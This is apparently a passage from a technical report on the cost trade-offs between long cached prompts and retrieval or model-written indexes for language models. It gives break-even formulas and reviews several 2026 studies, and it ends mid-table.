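Vercel, a company that passes requests on to model providers, lists a cache hit rate of 96% for this model on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. If the figure refers to tokens, Vercel's customers paid the uncached rate for only about one token in 25. In OpenAI's announcement, GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, says that the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, fell by more than half within several months, measured over billions of requests. A drop from 10% to 5%, for example, would cut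 the input bill by about a third. He doesn't give the share itself, and his statement appears in OpenAI's own advertising for the feature.

Such high hit rates are plausible for agents, which send many requests that each repeat the earlier text and add to it. Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and model output. Over 100 steps, it sends 11.9 million input tokens, of which 218,000 are new, so the hit rate can reach 98%. With Opus 5.5, the input costs $47.60 without caching and $3.43 with it.

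Cached reads make up $2.34 of that bill, because the provider charges for the agent's whole history again at every step. After 200 steps, the input costs $10.77, about three times as much as after 100. Caching lowers the bill, but the total still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though the price of each request is proportional to its length.

In a company's question-answering service, all technicians' prompts share the same opening, so the cache hit rate depends on how often anyone asks a question. Nearly all requests can use the cache if a question arrives every minute, but almost none can if only a few arrive each day, unless the provider offers long cache storage.

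### Where the cache is kept

A server can hold a KV cache in the chip's memory, in the machine's ordinary memory, on the machine's disks, or in network storage. Chip memory is the fastest and most expensive. The table below compares three of these options with recomputing the cache, for the pump manuals and a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B. The cache takes up 164 GB. The assumptions are that a chip with 80 GB of memory rents for $3.50 an hour, that the machine's disks deliver 56 GB per second, and that network storage delivers 10 GB per second and costs $0.20 per GB per month.

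| Method | Cost per hour of storage | Time until the cache is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | $7.18 | none |
| The machine's own disks | part of the machine's rent | 3 seconds |
| Network storage | $0.04 | 16 seconds |
| Recomputing on eight chips | none | about 4 minutes |

(The last row uses the speed of 213 trillion operations per second from the A100 measurements in the second section. Newer chips would take less time.)

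Recomputing the cache would occupy eight chips for four minutes, which costs $1.82 at this rent. Storing it costs the same amount after 15 minutes in chip memory or about 40 hours in network storage. A provider with this model should therefore remove the cache from chip memory if it expects no further question within 15 minutes, but keeping it in network storage for a day costs less than recomputing it. Ordinary memory is a useful middle option, though a terabyte holds only six caches of this size.

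These numbers depend heavily on the model's design. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compressed attention, the cache for the manuals would take up about 4 GB, and holding it in chip memory would cost less than 20 cents an hour.

Google's prices for its third-generation models include an hourly storage charge of $4.50 per million tokens for the Pro model, $1.00 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and $0.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026. Storing the manuals for the Pro model costs $2.25 an hour, and each question that uses the cache saves $1.80, so the customer needs to ask at least five questions every four hours to break even. Flash-Lite needs nearly four questions an hour, because its input is so cheap that each question saves less.

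OpenAI's 12-hour option also implies a storage price. The customer pays an extra $10 per million tokens for another 11.5 hours, or about $0.87 per million tokens per hour. At the rent assumed above, keeping a cache like Llama 3.1 70B's in chip memory would cost about $14 per million tokens per hour. OpenAI's caches are probably much smaller than that, or spend most of their time in cheaper storage.

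### Preloaded caches instead of retrieval

Cache-augmented generation is a proposal to replace retrieval with a KV cache of the whole document collection. The system processes all documents once, before any question arrives, and saves the cache. For each question, it loads the cache, appends the question and generates the answer. It then deletes the keys and values of the question and answer, so that only those of the documents remain.

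The method removes the search step, so a search can't miss a relevant passage, such as the rule about dusty sites.

The context window is the first limit on how much text a prompt can hold. The copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues indexed in 2020 has about 2.8 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts. The pump manuals fit in the window, as would a company's handbook or a medium-sized codebase.

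Storing caches gets expensive when there are many collections. The text of the manuals is about 2 MB, and its cache in the 70B model is about 80,000 times larger. A software company with a thousand customers, each with manuals this long, would have to store 164 TB of caches, which would cost about $33,000 a month at the network price assumed above. OpenAI's file search, a hosted form of retrieval, charges $0.10 per GB per day for storage after the first gigabyte, which is free, and $2.50 per thousand searches.

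Preloading saves prefill computation but doesn't speed up decoding, which is slower with a long cache. The 77-fold drop in throughput that Eyuboglu and colleagues measured would therefore affect cache-augmented generation too.

A preloaded cache is harder to update than a retrieval index. When one manual is revised, a retrieval system can replace only that manual's passages, while a cache has to be rebuilt from the first changed token onward. If the company switches to a new model to write the answers, it has to process the entire collection again to rebuild the cache, but it can keep a retrieval index because a separate encoder produced the embeddings.

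The method works best for a small, stable collection that gets frequent questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for one 40,000-token manual takes up 5.2 GB, so an 80 GB chip that also holds the model's weights has room for twelve such caches.

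## How many queries does it take for an index to pay for itself?

An embedding index for the pump manuals costs about one cent and saves money from the first question. An index that Claude Opus 5.5 writes itself, such as a set of summaries, costs $4.00 or more. It saves money from the third question if questions are rare, but only from the 21st if the manuals always stay in the cache.

### The basic formula

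An index has a one-time cost and makes each query cheaper. The break-even number N* is the number of queries after which the savings have covered that cost:

N* = one-time cost / (cost per long query − cost per retrieved query)

The question and the answer cost about the same with or without an index, so the comparison can leave them out. With Opus 5.5 and no caching, rereading the manuals' 500,000 tokens costs $2.00 per question. If the software instead retrieves 5,000 tokens, or about twelve passages, the cost falls to $0.02, a saving of $1.98 per question.

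Embeddings are very cheap. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares long prompts with a memory system that extracts facts from past conversations and retrieves some of them for each query. Embedding 1.842 million tokens cost $0.037, or $0.02 per million. At that rate, an index of the manuals costs one cent, and N* is 0.01 / 1.98, or about 0.005. Google charges ten times as much for Gemini Embedding 2, but the index would still cost only ten cents, far less than it saves on the first question.

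In other systems, a language model reads the text and writes the index as summaries, lists of facts or descriptions of how parts of the text relate. Such an index could record that the rule about dusty sites also applies to the P-40's filter, which a search for similar passages might miss. This kind of index costs more to build because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If Opus 5.5 reads the 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000, the reading and the writing cost $2.00 each. N* is then 4.00 / 1.98 = 2.02, so the index is cheaper from the third question.

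*The Efficiency Frontier* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off as an average cost per query: the cost of the query itself plus the one-time cost divided by the number of queries, N. Over 100 questions, the $4.00 index adds $0.04 to each, for a total of $0.06 per question. The paper's formula counts tokens instead of dollars, so it does not reflect the higher price of output tokens.

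### Caching gives long prompts a one-time cost too

With prompt caching, the first question about the manuals costs W = $2.50 and each later one R = $0.10, as long as the cache stays warm, meaning that it has not expired. If building the index costs B and each retrieved query costs S, the totals after N questions are:

long prompts: W + (N − 1) × R

index: B + N × S

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit use the same two equations. The totals are equal when

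N* = (B − (W − R)) / (R − S)

The index written by Opus 5.5 breaks even after (4.00 − 2.40) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 20 questions. Both methods have cost $4.40 by then, and the index is cheaper from the 21st question on.

The break-even number would have been half as large with the previous model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input, $6.25 for cache writes and $25 for output. At those prices, the same index cost $5.00 and paid for itself from the tenth question on. Anthropic then cut the price of cached input more than the other prices, which lowered the cost of long prompts more than the cost of the index.

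The next table shows, for each model, the number of questions at which indexing becomes cheaper than rereading the text, if the same model writes the index and answers the questions. It assumes that customers use caching only when it saves them money.

| Model | Cost of index | Without caching | With a warm cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | 3rd | 10th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | 3rd | 21st |
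| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | 3rd | 27th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | 3rd | 52nd |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | 2nd | 2nd |

An index takes the most questions to pay for itself with Fable 5.2, because the model's cached tokens cost only 2.5% of the input price. It takes the fewest with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's surcharge applies to a prompt containing all the manuals but not to the smaller pieces the model can use to write the index.

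### Who writes the index, and how much

With a warm cache, small changes in the price of the index have a large effect on N*, because the customer has to recover only the part of that price above W − R, or $2.40. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batch processing, where the customer does not need the results immediately. The discount lowers the cost of the index to $2.00, so the index pays off from the second question instead of the 21st.

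A smaller model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, can also write the index. Each of the twelve manuals is short enough for the lower of its two rates, so the whole index costs ten cents and saves money from the first question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also used a smaller model for this step, with GPT-5-nano extracting the facts and the larger GPT-5-mini answering the questions. However, the smaller model may write a worse index.

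The assumption that the model reads the text once and writes a fifth of its length may be too optimistic. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit indexed 500 conversation histories totaling 50.8 million tokens. GPT-5-nano read 122.6 million tokens and wrote 41.6 million, or 2.4 tokens read and 0.8 written for each token of the original. The facts they embedded came to only 1.8 million tokens. Most of the output was probably reasoning and bookkeeping, which the customer pays for even though it is not stored in the index.

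At those ratios, indexing the manuals would cost $13.02 with Opus 5.5 and 33 cents with Haiku 5.5. The Opus index would pay for itself by the seventh question without caching and by the 133rd with a warm cache.

### How often questions arrive

Anthropic's five-minute cache expires five minutes after its last use. If it always expired before the next question, a customer who wrote the text to the cache again each time would pay $2.50 per question, and the $4.00 index would be cheaper from the second question. That customer would do better to turn caching off and pay $2.00 per question, in which case the index would be cheaper from the third.

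Anthropic charges twice the input price to keep a cache for an hour, which comes to $4.00 for the manuals, the same as the index. In Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service, caches normally expire after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, but Microsoft's *prompt caching* also describes an option to keep them for up to 24 hours.

If questions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and the cache lasts τ hours after each use, then the share of questions that come too late is

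f = e^(−λτ)

At one question every five minutes, 37% of questions miss the five-minute cache. Each long query after the first then costs R + f × (W − R) on average, where f is the fraction of misses. That comes to $0.98, compared with $0.10 if every question hit the cache. At one question per minute, fewer than 1% miss it and the average is $0.12.

An index therefore pays off after fewer questions when questions are rare, although it may take longer to do so. With one question a day, the $4.00 index is cheaper from the third question, on the third day. With one question a minute, it is cheaper from the 17th, after about a quarter of an hour.

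### Updates, storage and engineering

Suppose the company revises one of the twelve manuals, and each is equally likely to change. With caching, the server has to reprocess the revised manual and those after it, an average of 6.5 manuals, which adds $1.30 to the cost of the next question. The $4.00 index needs a new section only for the revised manual, which costs $0.33, and new embeddings for that manual cost less than a tenth of a cent.

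If a revision comes every ten questions, this difference saves the index owner about ten cents more per question, and N* falls from 20 to 9. But some model-written indexes include parts that depend on the whole text, such as a list of contradictions between manuals. If each revision requires a complete $4.00 rebuild, the index pays off only when revisions are at least 34 questions apart on average.

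Storage adds almost nothing to the cost of the index. The embeddings that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used have 1,536 numbers per vector. At four bytes per number, the index's 1,250 vectors take up less than 8 MB, well within the free storage of OpenAI's hosted file search. The search fee adds a quarter of a cent to each question, but the index still breaks even at the 21st question.

Engineering can cost far more than all of these. Suppose a developer spends a week building and testing the search, for $4,000, while the embeddings cost one cent. At a saving of $1.98 per question, the company recovers the $4,000 after about 2,000 questions. With a warm cache, the saving is only eight cents per question, so it takes about 50,000. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit leave such costs, including database hosting, out of their model. A hosted search service avoids much of this work, but someone still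 has to check whether it finds the right passages.

The full formula with all these terms is

N* = (F + B − (W − A)) / (A − S + (u − v)/m)

F is the fixed engineering cost, and A is the average cost of a long query after the first, including queries that miss the cache. S now includes search fees and storage. Each revision adds u to the cost of long prompts and v to the cost of the index, and m is the average number of questions between revisions. Without caching, W and A are both $2.00. If there are also no revisions and no engineering cost, the formula reduces to the basic one.

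### Why the length of the text matters little

It might seem that an index pays off sooner for longer texts, because each long query costs more. Under linear prices, however, the index becomes more expensive at the same rate. Reading the text once costs the input price, and writing a fifth of its length at five times the price costs the same again. The index therefore costs as much as two long queries, whatever the length. If the text has n tokens and the software retrieves r of them, then without caching

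N* = 2 / (1 − r/n)

With r = 5,000, N* is 2.2 for a text of 50,000 tokens, 2.02 for 500,000 and 2.01 for a million. N* depends on length only through r/n, the share of the text that the software retrieves, and this share is already tiny in a long text.

With a warm cache, the formula for Opus 5.5 becomes

N* = 0.8 / (0.05 − r/n)

The 0.8 is the cost of the index minus W − R, measured in uncached readings of the text. Here the length matters more.

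| Text length (tokens) | Share retrieved | Index written by Opus 5.5 is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | never |
| 200,000 | 2.5% | 33rd question |
| 500,000 | 1% | 21st |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 18th |

For even longer texts, N* would approach 16. Using older prices, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that the break-even point for their memory system similarly fell from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 9 at 500,000.

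The limit at 100,000 tokens exists because a cached token costs a twentieth as much as a new one. The retrieved passages change with each question, so the customer pays the full input price for them. Retrieval saves money only if it leaves out more than 95% of the text.

Reading an entire 40,000-token manual from the cache costs $0.008 per question, while reading 5,000 retrieved tokens costs $0.02. Filling the cache costs $0.20 upfront, so if it stays warm, long prompts become cheaper in total than even an embedding index from the 16th question.

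### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how many questions it takes for an index of the manuals to become cheaper than long prompts with Opus 5.5. The base case has a cache that is always warm, no revisions and 5,000 retrieved tokens, or 1% of the text. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions. Customers use no cache, the five-minute cache or the one-hour cache, whichever costs least in total. The $13.02 column takes its ratios of tokens read and written from the memory system.

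| Assumption | Embedding index, $0.01 | Opus-written index, $4.00 | Opus-written index, $13.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1st | 21st | 133rd |
| One question per minute, at random | 1st | 17th | 114th |
| One question every five minutes | 1st | 3rd | 114th |
| One question per hour | 1st | 3rd | 7th |
| One manual revised every 100 questions | 1st | 18th | 130th |
| One manual revised every 10 questions | 1st | 10th | 105th |
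| Revision every 100 questions, index rebuilt completely | 1st | 31st | never |
| 0.2% of the text retrieved | 1st | 17th | 111th |
| 4% retrieved | 1st | 81st | 531st |
| 10% retrieved | 1st to 23rd only | never | never |

The embedding index is cheaper in nearly every case because it costs almost nothing to build or update. The exception is when the software retrieves so much text for each question that processing it costs more than reading all the manuals from the cache.

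The query rate matters most for the model-written indexes. At one question every five minutes, the cheapest way to use long prompts is the one-hour cache, which costs $4.00 to fill and $0.10 for each question after that. The $4.00 index costs no more to build than the cache costs to fill, so it pays off from the third question. The $13.02 index costs about $9 more and saves only eight cents per question, so it pays off only from the 114th.

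### The same comparison by computation

List prices reflect the quadratic term only through surcharges. A company that runs an open model on its own chips pays directly for computation, so the length of the text affects its costs more.

Suppose a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and a context window large enough for all the manuals, writes the index in 50 steps. In each step it reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Attention takes little compute because no prompt is long. Decode uses chips less efficiently than prefill, so the estimate counts each operation for written tokens five times, following the price ratio. With that weighting, building the index takes about 20,000 trillion operations. Reading all the manuals in one prompt takes about 74,000 trillion, so N* is 0.28 and the index saves compute from the first question.

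The table shows N* without caching for different text lengths. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro column uses the fourth section's rough operation counts for the model's compressed attention.

| Text length (tokens) | N* by Opus 5.5's prices | N* by computation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | N* by computation, Llama 3.1 8B shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 500,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
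| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.15 |

With full attention, doubling the length of a very long text almost halves N*, because the work of writing the index doubles while the work of each long query nearly quadruples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much smaller quadratic term, so its results are closer to those calculated with linear prices.

This advantage disappears if the model has to process all the manuals together to write the index, for example to find contradictions. Each token of the index then attends to more than 500,000 earlier ones. For the Llama-shaped model, the break-even number of questions, N*, rises from 0.28 to 3.1, so the index reduces total computation starting with the fourth question.

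When the manuals are already in the cache, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 60 trillion operations to answer a 100-token question in 200 tokens. With 5,000 retrieved tokens instead, it takes about 575 trillion, because it has to process the passages from scratch. Even an embedding index, which takes less computation to set up than the cache, would require more operations in total after about 150 questions. This count leaves out storage and memory traffic, but the model's cache is small, so a company that gets questions all day might do better without an index.

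### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the text fits in the context window. Under OpenAI's input limit for GPT-6 Astra, a collection of two million tokens would need at least three prompts per question, plus another to combine the answers. The cost of this can be calculated, but no prompt would let the model connect a sentence in the first part with one in the last.

The formula also assumes that the index can handle every question. Suppose some questions, such as which manuals disagree about lubricants, need the full text, and the software recognizes them and sends all the manuals for $2.00. Retrieval saves eight cents on each of the other questions compared with a warm cache. If more than 4% of questions need the full text, their extra cost outweighs these savings, and it's cheaper to answer every question from the cache. If 1% do, the $4.00 index pays off from the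 27th question instead of the 21st. When questions are so rare that caching doesn't help, falling back to the full text costs no more than an ordinary long query, so the index can still save money even if most questions need the full text.

If the company doesn't know how many questions will come, it can limit the risk by using long prompts until they have cost as much as the index would, and then building the index. Without caching, it would pay $4.00 for the first two questions and build the $4.00 index before the third. In the worst case, the third question is the last, and the company has spent $8.02 instead of the $4.06 it would have spent by building the index at the start. This rule never costs more than about twice as much as the best choice in hindsight.

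N* accounts only for cost, not for the quality of the answers. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on questions about the manuals of three manufacturing machines. Long prompts gave correct answers 73.1% of the time and retrieval by embeddings 65.4%, but long prompts cost 26 times as much per query. An index that pays for itself at the first query can still be the wrong choice if its extra errors cost more than it saves in tokens.

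## What break-even points have been measured?

In studies from 2026, the break-even point ranges from the first question to never. Much of the spread comes from how the studies treat caching and what they include in the cost of the index. Most calculated the break-even point from the measured costs of building an index and answering a question, and few measured the total cost of asking many questions about the same text.

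### A memory of past conversations

In March 2026, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared the fact-based memory system described in the previous section with sending GPT-5-mini the complete chat history. The memory system ran on Mem0, an open-source program, and gave the same model the 20 stored facts closest to each question, about 1,000 tokens.

The cost figures come from LongMemEval, a test with 500 chat histories of about 100,000 tokens each. Building the memory cost 4.4 cents per history. After one question, the memory system had cost 4.5 cents in total, compared with 2.7 cents for using the full history. The memory system was slightly cheaper by the tenth question (5.7 cents against 5.9) and 26% cheaper by the twentieth (7.0 against 9.5). But it answered only 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5-mini with the full history.

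The test has one question per history, so nobody observed a tenth turn. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the later turns from list prices, assuming that the server always found the history in its cache and charged 90% less for it. They repeated the calculation for other lengths:

| Length of history (tokens) | Memory cheaper from | Building the memory (cents) | Full history, first turn (cents) | Full history, each later turn (cents) |
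|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 13th turn | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 10th turn | 4.30 | 2.61 | 0.36 |
| 200,000 | 9th turn | 8.59 | 5.11 | 0.61 |
| 500,000 | 9th turn | 21.48 | 12.61 | 1.36 |

The break-even point levels off because the largest costs all grow in proportion to the history. Per million tokens, building the memory costs $0.43, reading the history for the first time costs $0.25, and rereading it from the cache costs $0.025. In the previous section's formula, B − (W − R) is 0.43 − 0.225 = 0.205. If the retrieved facts were free, the break-even point would be 0.205 / 0.025 = 8.2 turns, so the memory system would be cheaper from the ninth turn.

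The retrieved facts cost about $0.00026 per turn, however long the history is. Rereading 30,000 cached tokens costs only $0.00075, so the facts cancel a third of the saving from not rereading and delay the break-even point to turn 13. At 500,000 tokens, they cancel only 2% of the saving. This memory system would never pay off for a history of less than about 10,000 tokens.

The break-even point depends much more on the cache discount than on the length of the history. With no discount, the memory would pay off from the second turn at all four lengths. If cached tokens cost 5% of the input price, as they do for several newer models, the break-even point for long histories would rise from the ninth turn to the 16th.

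### Conversations that keep growing

*Total Recall at What Cost?* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, August 2026) used a history that grew during the test, whereas the March study's history was complete before the first question. A language model wrote conversations of up to 400 turns, and the researchers replayed them through three memory systems, eight times for each setting. Mem0 and Hindsight updated their memories every ten turns, while Mastra Observational Memory condensed messages only after 30,000 tokens of them had accumulated.

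The baseline sent the full transcript at every turn, so its total cost grew roughly with the square of the number of turns. A memory system whose cost per turn stays nearly flat must eventually become cheaper in total, but the conversation may end first. For conversations of 400 turns, the table shows the turn from which each system's total cost stayed below the baseline's, counting the first turn as turn 0.

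| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens per turn | Mem0 | Hindsight | Mastra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, low | 50 | 23 | 223 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 26B, low | 200 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medium | 50 | 21 | 224 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medium | 200 | 0 | 61 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 50 | 260 | never | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 200 | 82 | 356 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 50 | 342 | never | 62 |
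| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 200 | 40 | never | 28 |

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of memory system. Mem0 wrote about 1.3 tokens for every token it read with gpt-oss-20b, including many reasoning tokens, but only 0.55 with Gemma, which produced no reasoning. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so a 100-turn conversation cost about 6 cents with gpt-oss-20b and 2 cents with Gemma.

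Some entries are less certain than they look. The last "never" for Hindsight might have been a break-even point if the full-transcript run had finished. Hindsight cost $0.869 over 400 turns, while the full transcript had cost $0.858 by turn 374, when a server error ended the run. At the same rate of growth, the transcript would have cost about $0.98 by turn 400. Hindsight also used the same model to build its memory in all four settings, because its configuration overrode the researchers' choice. Mastra's early savings are hard to explain. A conversation with 50 tokens per turn contains only 20,000 tokens, so it should end before Mastra condenses anything, unless the model's replies count toward the limit that triggers condensing.

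The researchers also tested whether conversation length and message size are enough to predict the number of input tokens per turn. They fitted a formula to all but one combination of length and message size, then used it to predict the remaining one. The average error was 3% to 5% for the full transcript, 18% to 22% for Mem0, 46% to 48% for Hindsight and 41% to 69% for Mastra. A memory system's cost depends on when it updates its memory and how much it has stored, so a company can't work out the break-even point from the length of its conversations alone. However, the formula was fitted to only a few combinations, and a model of each system's internal steps might predict the number of tokens more accurately.

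Sending the full transcript earned some caching discount, but much less than large providers now offer. Groq, the first-choice provider for gpt-oss-20b, charges half price for cached input. Over 374 turns of 200 tokens, the baseline sent about 14 million input tokens, which would have cost $1.05 at Groq's full price. The recorded total was only $0.858, even including the answers, so Groq must have billed at least 37% of the input at half price. DeepInfra, the first-choice provider for Gemma, lists no cached price, which may be one reason memory often broke even sooner with that model.

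A larger discount could reverse many of these results. If every earlier turn were cached and billed at 5% of the input price, the input for all 400 turns would cost about 7 cents with gpt-oss-20b. The memory systems cost between 10 cents (Mastra at low effort) and 87 cents (Hindsight at medium effort) for the same conversation. The answers would add a little to the 7 cents, and Mastra would get cheaper too, because it resends text that a server can cache. Mem0 would save less because much of its cost is output.

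### Screenplays and contracts

For collections of documents, *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (Pham, 2026) measures an index written by a language model. GPT-5 turned each of ten film scripts into linked pages of plain text, with an overview, categories such as characters and events below it, and a page for each character or event. To answer a question, the model starts at the overview and follows the most relevant links.

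Indexing the ten film scripts took 2.1 million input tokens, and answering 295 questions with the indexes took another 1.2 million, or about 4,100 per question. Sending the full script each time took 12 million, or about 41,000 per question. Indexing therefore breaks even after 57 questions, or about six per film. Accuracy was similar, at 55.9% with the index and 52.9% with the full script.

A break-even point of six questions is higher than the two or three calculated in the previous section for an uncached text. The ten scripts contain only about 410,000 tokens, so building the index took the equivalent of reading each script five times. Pham counts only input tokens, and including the cost of writing the index would raise the break-even point.

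With a 90% discount for cached tokens, rereading a cached script of 41,000 tokens would cost as much as reading 4,100 new tokens, the same number that a question uses with the index. The index would then save nothing per question and never recover its cost, unless the server could also cache much of it.

In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) paid for real cache writes and reads. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty questions about six legal agreements totaling 163,000 tokens. With the full text in the prompt, the first question cost 61 cents and each later one about 5 cents, for a total of $1.61. Embedding search, followed by a second model that reordered the results, retrieved about 9,400 tokens per question and cost $0.64 in total. Another Claude model judged the answers from search to be as good as those from the full text on 16 of the 18 questions answerable from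 the agreements.

The researchers also derived a length limit like the one in the previous section. When cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the limit is ten times the length of the retrieved passages, or about 94,000 tokens here. A single agreement of 35,000 tokens is below the limit, so the cached full text becomes cheaper in total after about seven questions. At current Claude Sonnet prices, cached input costs a twentieth as much as new input, which doubles the limit to 188,000 tokens. The full set of agreements would then also be below the limit, and the cached text would become cheaper after about 155 questions.

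Hany and colleagues tested a second index that lists every clause with a short summary, labels and cross-references. The model reads this list first and picks up to ten clauses. The list has 98,600 tokens, 60% of the length of the agreements, so the twenty questions still cost $1.21, a saving of 40 cents. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the index. Just reading the agreements once at Sonnet's price costs 49 cents, more than the index saved. Hany and colleagues work for Syntheia, a company that sells this kind of index.

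Some indexes take fewer tokens to build relative to the queries they serve. *Structure then Query* (2026) reports that building its index took as many tokens as about 1.5 queries, and that it had the lowest average token use over 500 queries on each of three collections. The ratio is probably this low because these are analytical queries over whole collections of documents, and a single one can require reading a lot of text.

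### Code and agent logs

Studies of code rarely compare indexing with rereading the full text, because many codebases don't fit in a prompt. The fifteen codebases in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) average 1.4 million tokens. Embedding all of them cost $0.43, while running the agents that answered the questions cost $1,591. Assigning the full embedding cost to a single version of the experiment would add only $0.0006 per question.

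An agent can also search files directly, without an index, using tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given string. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested whether a coding agent benefits from an index that covers meaning, exact words and which functions call each other. With the index, the agent's runs were no more expensive. It solved somewhat more tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.080). If an index doesn't lower the cost per task, it has no break-even point and is worth building only for better results.

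For code too, the cost depends heavily on how the index is built. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) tested two maps of how the parts of a program relate, using 15 questions about one codebase. The map made by a parser, which reads code by fixed rules, cost modestly more than plain retrieval. The one made by a language model cost much more, and most of that went to building it.

The largest break-even numbers come from comparing one index with another. *CodeNib* (2026) compared structures for approximate vector search with an exact search through the same embeddings. One that sorts the embeddings into groups made up for its extra construction time after about 1,300 searches, and one that links neighboring embeddings did so after 2,300. The numbers are this large because exact search is already fast, so each approximate search saved very little time.

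In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems with an agent that searches the raw text. For questions about logs of what other agents had done, they report that LightMem, a light memory system, had used fewer total tokens than the searching agent after about two questions, and HippoRAG, which builds a graph of facts, after about 32. However, their table of averages shows HippoRAG using 12,800 tokens per question after the graph is finished, compared with 8,800 for the searching agent. By those averages HippoRAG would never break even, so the figure of 32 is doubtful.

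In the same tests, LightMem answered between 9% and 25% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of log, while a model with the full log in its prompt answered 27% to 44% correctly. HippoRAG's graph often lacked the step numbers and actions needed to answer the questions. Asking more questions would spread the work of building the graph over more answers, but it would not add the missing details.

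### Compressing a text of 1,300 tokens

Shen and colleagues tested their formula for the average cost per query on 5,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from different passages. GPT-5.4 mini received the full text, a selection from it, or a shorter version that a language model had written beforehand. They measured quality by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

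When each text serves only one question (N = 1), selecting 16 sentences by keywords reached an F1 of 0.78 with the fewest tokens, 566. With 100 questions per text (N = 100), a version compressed to two fifths of the length reached the same score with 424 tokens, 25% fewer. For an F1 of 0.80, the option that used the fewest tokens changed from the full text at N = 1 (1,308 tokens) to a version half as long at N = 100 (584 tokens).

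The study gives results for N = 1 and N = 100 questions, but the break-even points are much closer to 1. Compression takes perhaps 1,800 to 2,000 tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the shorter version it writes. By that rough estimate, compression uses fewer total tokens than rereading the full text from the third question onward, and fewer than keyword selection from about the twelfth. Both break-even points would come later if measured in dollars, because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

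The number of questions, N, was only entered into the formula. Nobody asked 100 questions about the same compressed text, and a summary might well lose details that later questions need. The texts are also too short to show much about long prompts. The full text in this study is 1,300 tokens, and the pump manuals are almost 400 times as long. At 1,300 tokens, attention adds only about 2% to the weight computation in a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

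### Where the 1,250-fold figure comes from

The often-repeated claim that retrieval is 1,250 times cheaper than a long prompt comes from *Longer context ≠ better*, a blog post by Elastic, which sells the search engine Elasticsearch. The post describes two queries about 303 of Elastic's articles, which total about a million tokens. In both, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to name the article that matched a quotation or a short description.

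| Query | Tokens sent with retrieval | Cost with retrieval | Cost with all articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 237 | $0.000029 | $0.102330 | 3,500 |
| Description | 1,328 | $0.000138 | $0.102348 | 740 |

Elastic averaged the two retrieval costs, rounded the result to $0.00008, and divided $0.10 by it to get a ratio of 1,250. The ratio is this high mostly because the search left out so much text. A million tokens is about 1,300 times the average retrieved prompt of 783 tokens. For the pump manuals, with 5,000 retrieved tokens, the same calculation gives a ratio of 100. Hamilton and colleagues, who studied machine manuals, paid about 12 cents per answer with long prompts and half a cent with retrieval.

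The queries suit a search engine unusually well. For the quotation, Elasticsearch found the only article containing that exact phrase and passed its title to the model, which only had to repeat it. Such short answers also cost almost nothing. A 200-token answer would cost about as much as the average retrieved prompt and halve the ratio.

Elastic's figure excludes the cost of building the index and running the search engine, and any caching discount. A 95% discount on the articles would reduce the ratio to about 60. Embedding a million tokens costs only about two cents at the price in the March study, so an index of these articles would still pay for itself with the first uncached question. Retrieval is cheaper in this example, as Elastic claims, but the factor of 1,250 doesn't carry over to other texts.

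### Why the results differ

The break-even point depends heavily on what the index is compared with. An index can easily save money over an uncached prompt of a million tokens, but saving money over a cached prompt or an agent that searches the files itself is much harder.

The cost of building an index also varies widely. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) calculates that building a HippoRAG graph for one collection cost $1.59 at the batch prices of GPT-4o mini, a small model. The same money would pay for about 28,000 answers, each based on five retrieved passages. Answers cost the same when plain embeddings retrieve the same number of passages, so the graph can't recover its extra cost through cheaper answers.

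The table gives building costs as multiples of the cost of reading the text once without caching. The figures for Shen and colleagues are the rough estimates from above.

| Study | Length of text (tokens) | Alternative to the index | Caching discount | Cost of building | Index cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
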